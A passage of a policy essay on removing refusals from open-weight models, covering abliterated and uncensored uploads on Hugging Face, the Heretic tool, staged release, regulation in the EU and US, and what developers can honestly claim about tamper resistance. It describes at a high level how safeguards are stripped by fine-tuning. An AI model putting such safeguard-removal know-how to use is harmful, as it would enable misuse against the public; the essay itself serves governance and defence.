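Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts many altered copies. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in July the site had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Transformer). The last tag refers to Heretic, a tool that removes refusals automatically.

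The number is good evidence that people alter models often and share the results openly. It is a poor measure of danger, because uploaders choose the tags themselves and a tag says little about the file:

- It doesn't show whether the refusals are really gone. One uploader claims that an altered GLM-5.3 refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests, but that is the uploader's own test.
- It doesn't show how capable the model is. A small model that answers everything may know nothing dangerous, and even a large one may have lost ability in the process.
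- It doesn't distinguish new work from repackaging. Several entries could be the same altered model in different file formats.
- It doesn't show who downloaded the model or why. Security testers, novelists and criminals might all choose the same file.
- It doesn't reveal whether the original had any defence against tampering, so the total can't tell us whether such defences deter anyone.

The count also leaves out altered models that have no such tag and those that people share elsewhere or keep to themselves.

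Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily give it any of these purposes, so it is hard to decide which altered models break the policy. In early October the site took down a GLM-5.3 model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up the same uploader's other altered models, including another GLM-5.3, and didn't answer questions about why it treated them differently.

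Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is different. This is a reasonable argument for moderation. A site can't recall copies already downloaded, but it can make altered models harder to find. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, replies that his tool only turns a model into "an answering machine" and that this doesn't make its use malicious.

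### What staging and withholding can achieve

If a model would be dangerous without its refusals, the developer can choose when to release it and to whom. Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should stage access or restrict it to approved users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

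Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. This follows from the evidence on safeguards, since the two thresholds could be closer together if refusals were hard to remove. They accept that the remaining risk depends on how durable the safeguards are, so in principle they would treat tamper resistance as lowering the risk, though they note that current methods are often easy to undo.

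The thresholds are rather loose. A developer has to weigh the model's ability, the likely attackers and the setting in which people will use the model against society's capacity to absorb the harm. Two companies could apply the thresholds honestly to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

Staging a release mainly gains time. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and repair flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's selected users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

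Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Two weeks of early access is long enough for a few partners to discover serious problems, but much too short to repair the world's software. Fasano and colleagues found the publicly released model easy to misuse. Staging helps if the developer is willing to change the model or keep the weights private in response to what early users find.

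### The case for keeping weights open

Open weights have benefits that a restricted service can't fully match. According to AISI, an organisation can run the model privately and keep its data on its own systems, adapt the model to its own work, and not worry that the provider will change or discontinue it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires the weights. Tse and colleagues add competition with a few large companies and better support for languages that commercial developers neglect.

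Many of these benefits depend on fine-tuning, so supporters of openness have good reason to judge a defence such as spectral deformation by its side effects as well as its strength.

Customers can also fine-tune the safeguards out of closed models, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gomes argues that restricting open weights is therefore misdirected. But the altered closed model stays on the provider's computers, where the provider can test it, monitor how the customer uses it and shut it down. The customer can't upload it for everyone else, whereas anyone who fine-tunes an open model can share the altered copy.

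Another argument is that restriction has already failed. A column in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues for working on better security instead. Saxe complains that defenders couldn't use Mythos while attackers had open models nearly as good. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI makes a related case for GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source programmers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, not only the organisations an American company selects. Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders can benefit from the model.

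These are strong reasons to give defenders wide access and to improve security, whatever any one developer decides. But timing can still matter. Even if every ability eventually becomes public, a developer that waits four months to release weights gives defenders that much more time to prepare.

The evidence of harm so far is thin. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. This is some evidence against a ban, but a month is short, and attacks with a privately run model are hard to trace to it. Other open models have reportedly been used in real attacks. A House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) cites public accounts of breaches at several large South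 Korean financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

### How present rules treat modification

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a provider from these duties. The provider must still evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks that may come from its development, release or use.

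The code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, deals with tampering more directly. Developers who sign it agree to make their safety measures sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. They must also consider how they will release the model and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. A developer who followed the code could hardly justify an open release by showing only that the unmodified model refuses harmful requests.

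The person who removes the safeguards may have no such duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Other laws can still apply, and Gomes points to the EU's 2024 product liability directive as a way to hold businesses responsible for modified models they deploy.

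US federal policy is much less strict about open releases. In August 2026, the Trump administration introduced voluntary safety checks for major developers' new models before release, but these don't cover open-source models, according to 商傳媒. No federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

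Two House committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, also raised concerns about China in a joint report published on 20 November. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains that their committees also examined whether American companies have a good domestic alternative. The report itself warns that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. It says that safeguards on the newest model from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, can be removed for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

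*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies examined and reports a warning that removing Chinese models later could take years and cost billions. The chairs group their recommendations under five aims: building an American alternative, knowing which models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies. None of these aims is about making safeguards harder to remove. An American model whose refusals were just as easy to remove would address the worry about dependence on China but not the worry about misuse.

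California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must publish a summary of their assessment before deploying a new frontier model. Deployment includes making a model available for others to modify, so an open release counts. The law mostly requires developers to disclose their practices and follow them, and lets them choose their safeguards.

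None of these rules reduces a developer's duties for making a model tamper-resistant. The EU code comes closest, because a safety measure that survives fine-tuning is more likely to count as adequate, but it doesn't specify a test that a defence must pass or a number of fine-tuning steps that it must withstand. Leaving this open is sensible, because the defences have done poorly in independent tests and a fixed standard could reward developers for resisting attacks that are already out of date.

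### What a developer can claim

Developers should begin a release document by saying that a capable user can probably remove the model's refusals, because the rest of the document is easier to interpret once that is clear. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a similar point in its assessment of GLM-5.2, writing that people who host an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are.

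*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for model cards. Its entries include whether the developer repeated the safety tests after each later stage of training and how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. The second entry matters most for decisions to release weights. Developers need to state that effort in training steps, examples, money or hours of work, because a word like "robust" doesn't specify how much is required.

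The claims a developer might want to make need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The released model refuses most harmful requests | Tests of the published weights, with the prompts and the evaluator named |
| Ordinary fine-tuning seldom weakens the refusals | Typical results over many harmless datasets, next to those for an undefended copy |
| Removing the refusals took at least a stated amount of training | The worst result from repeated and varied attacks, with the full range of data, steps and settings |
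| The model knows little about a hazardous subject | Filtering from the start of pretraining, attempts to relearn the subject, and tests with documents supplied |
| Even the worst modified version adds little risk | Malicious fine-tuning with a stated budget, compared with available models and with a fixed limit |

Only the last claim can justify releasing a model whose abilities might be seriously dangerous, because only that claim still holds after someone shares an altered copy. The second is well worth making for honest users. The third is about how long a particular attack took, and the developer should name the attacks it did not try. If the third claim depends on a protected component, like the gate that Huang and colleagues propose, the developer also has to disclose that.

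A developer shouldn't call a model tamper-proof, or write that its safeguards prevent misuse.

The document also needs a date, because a claim that a model adds little to what is already available depends on which other models were available that month, and a claim that it resists malicious fine-tuning depends on which attacks were known. If either claim stops being true, the developer can't withdraw the weights, but it can correct the document, tell the companies that built on the model, and apply a stricter limit to the next release.
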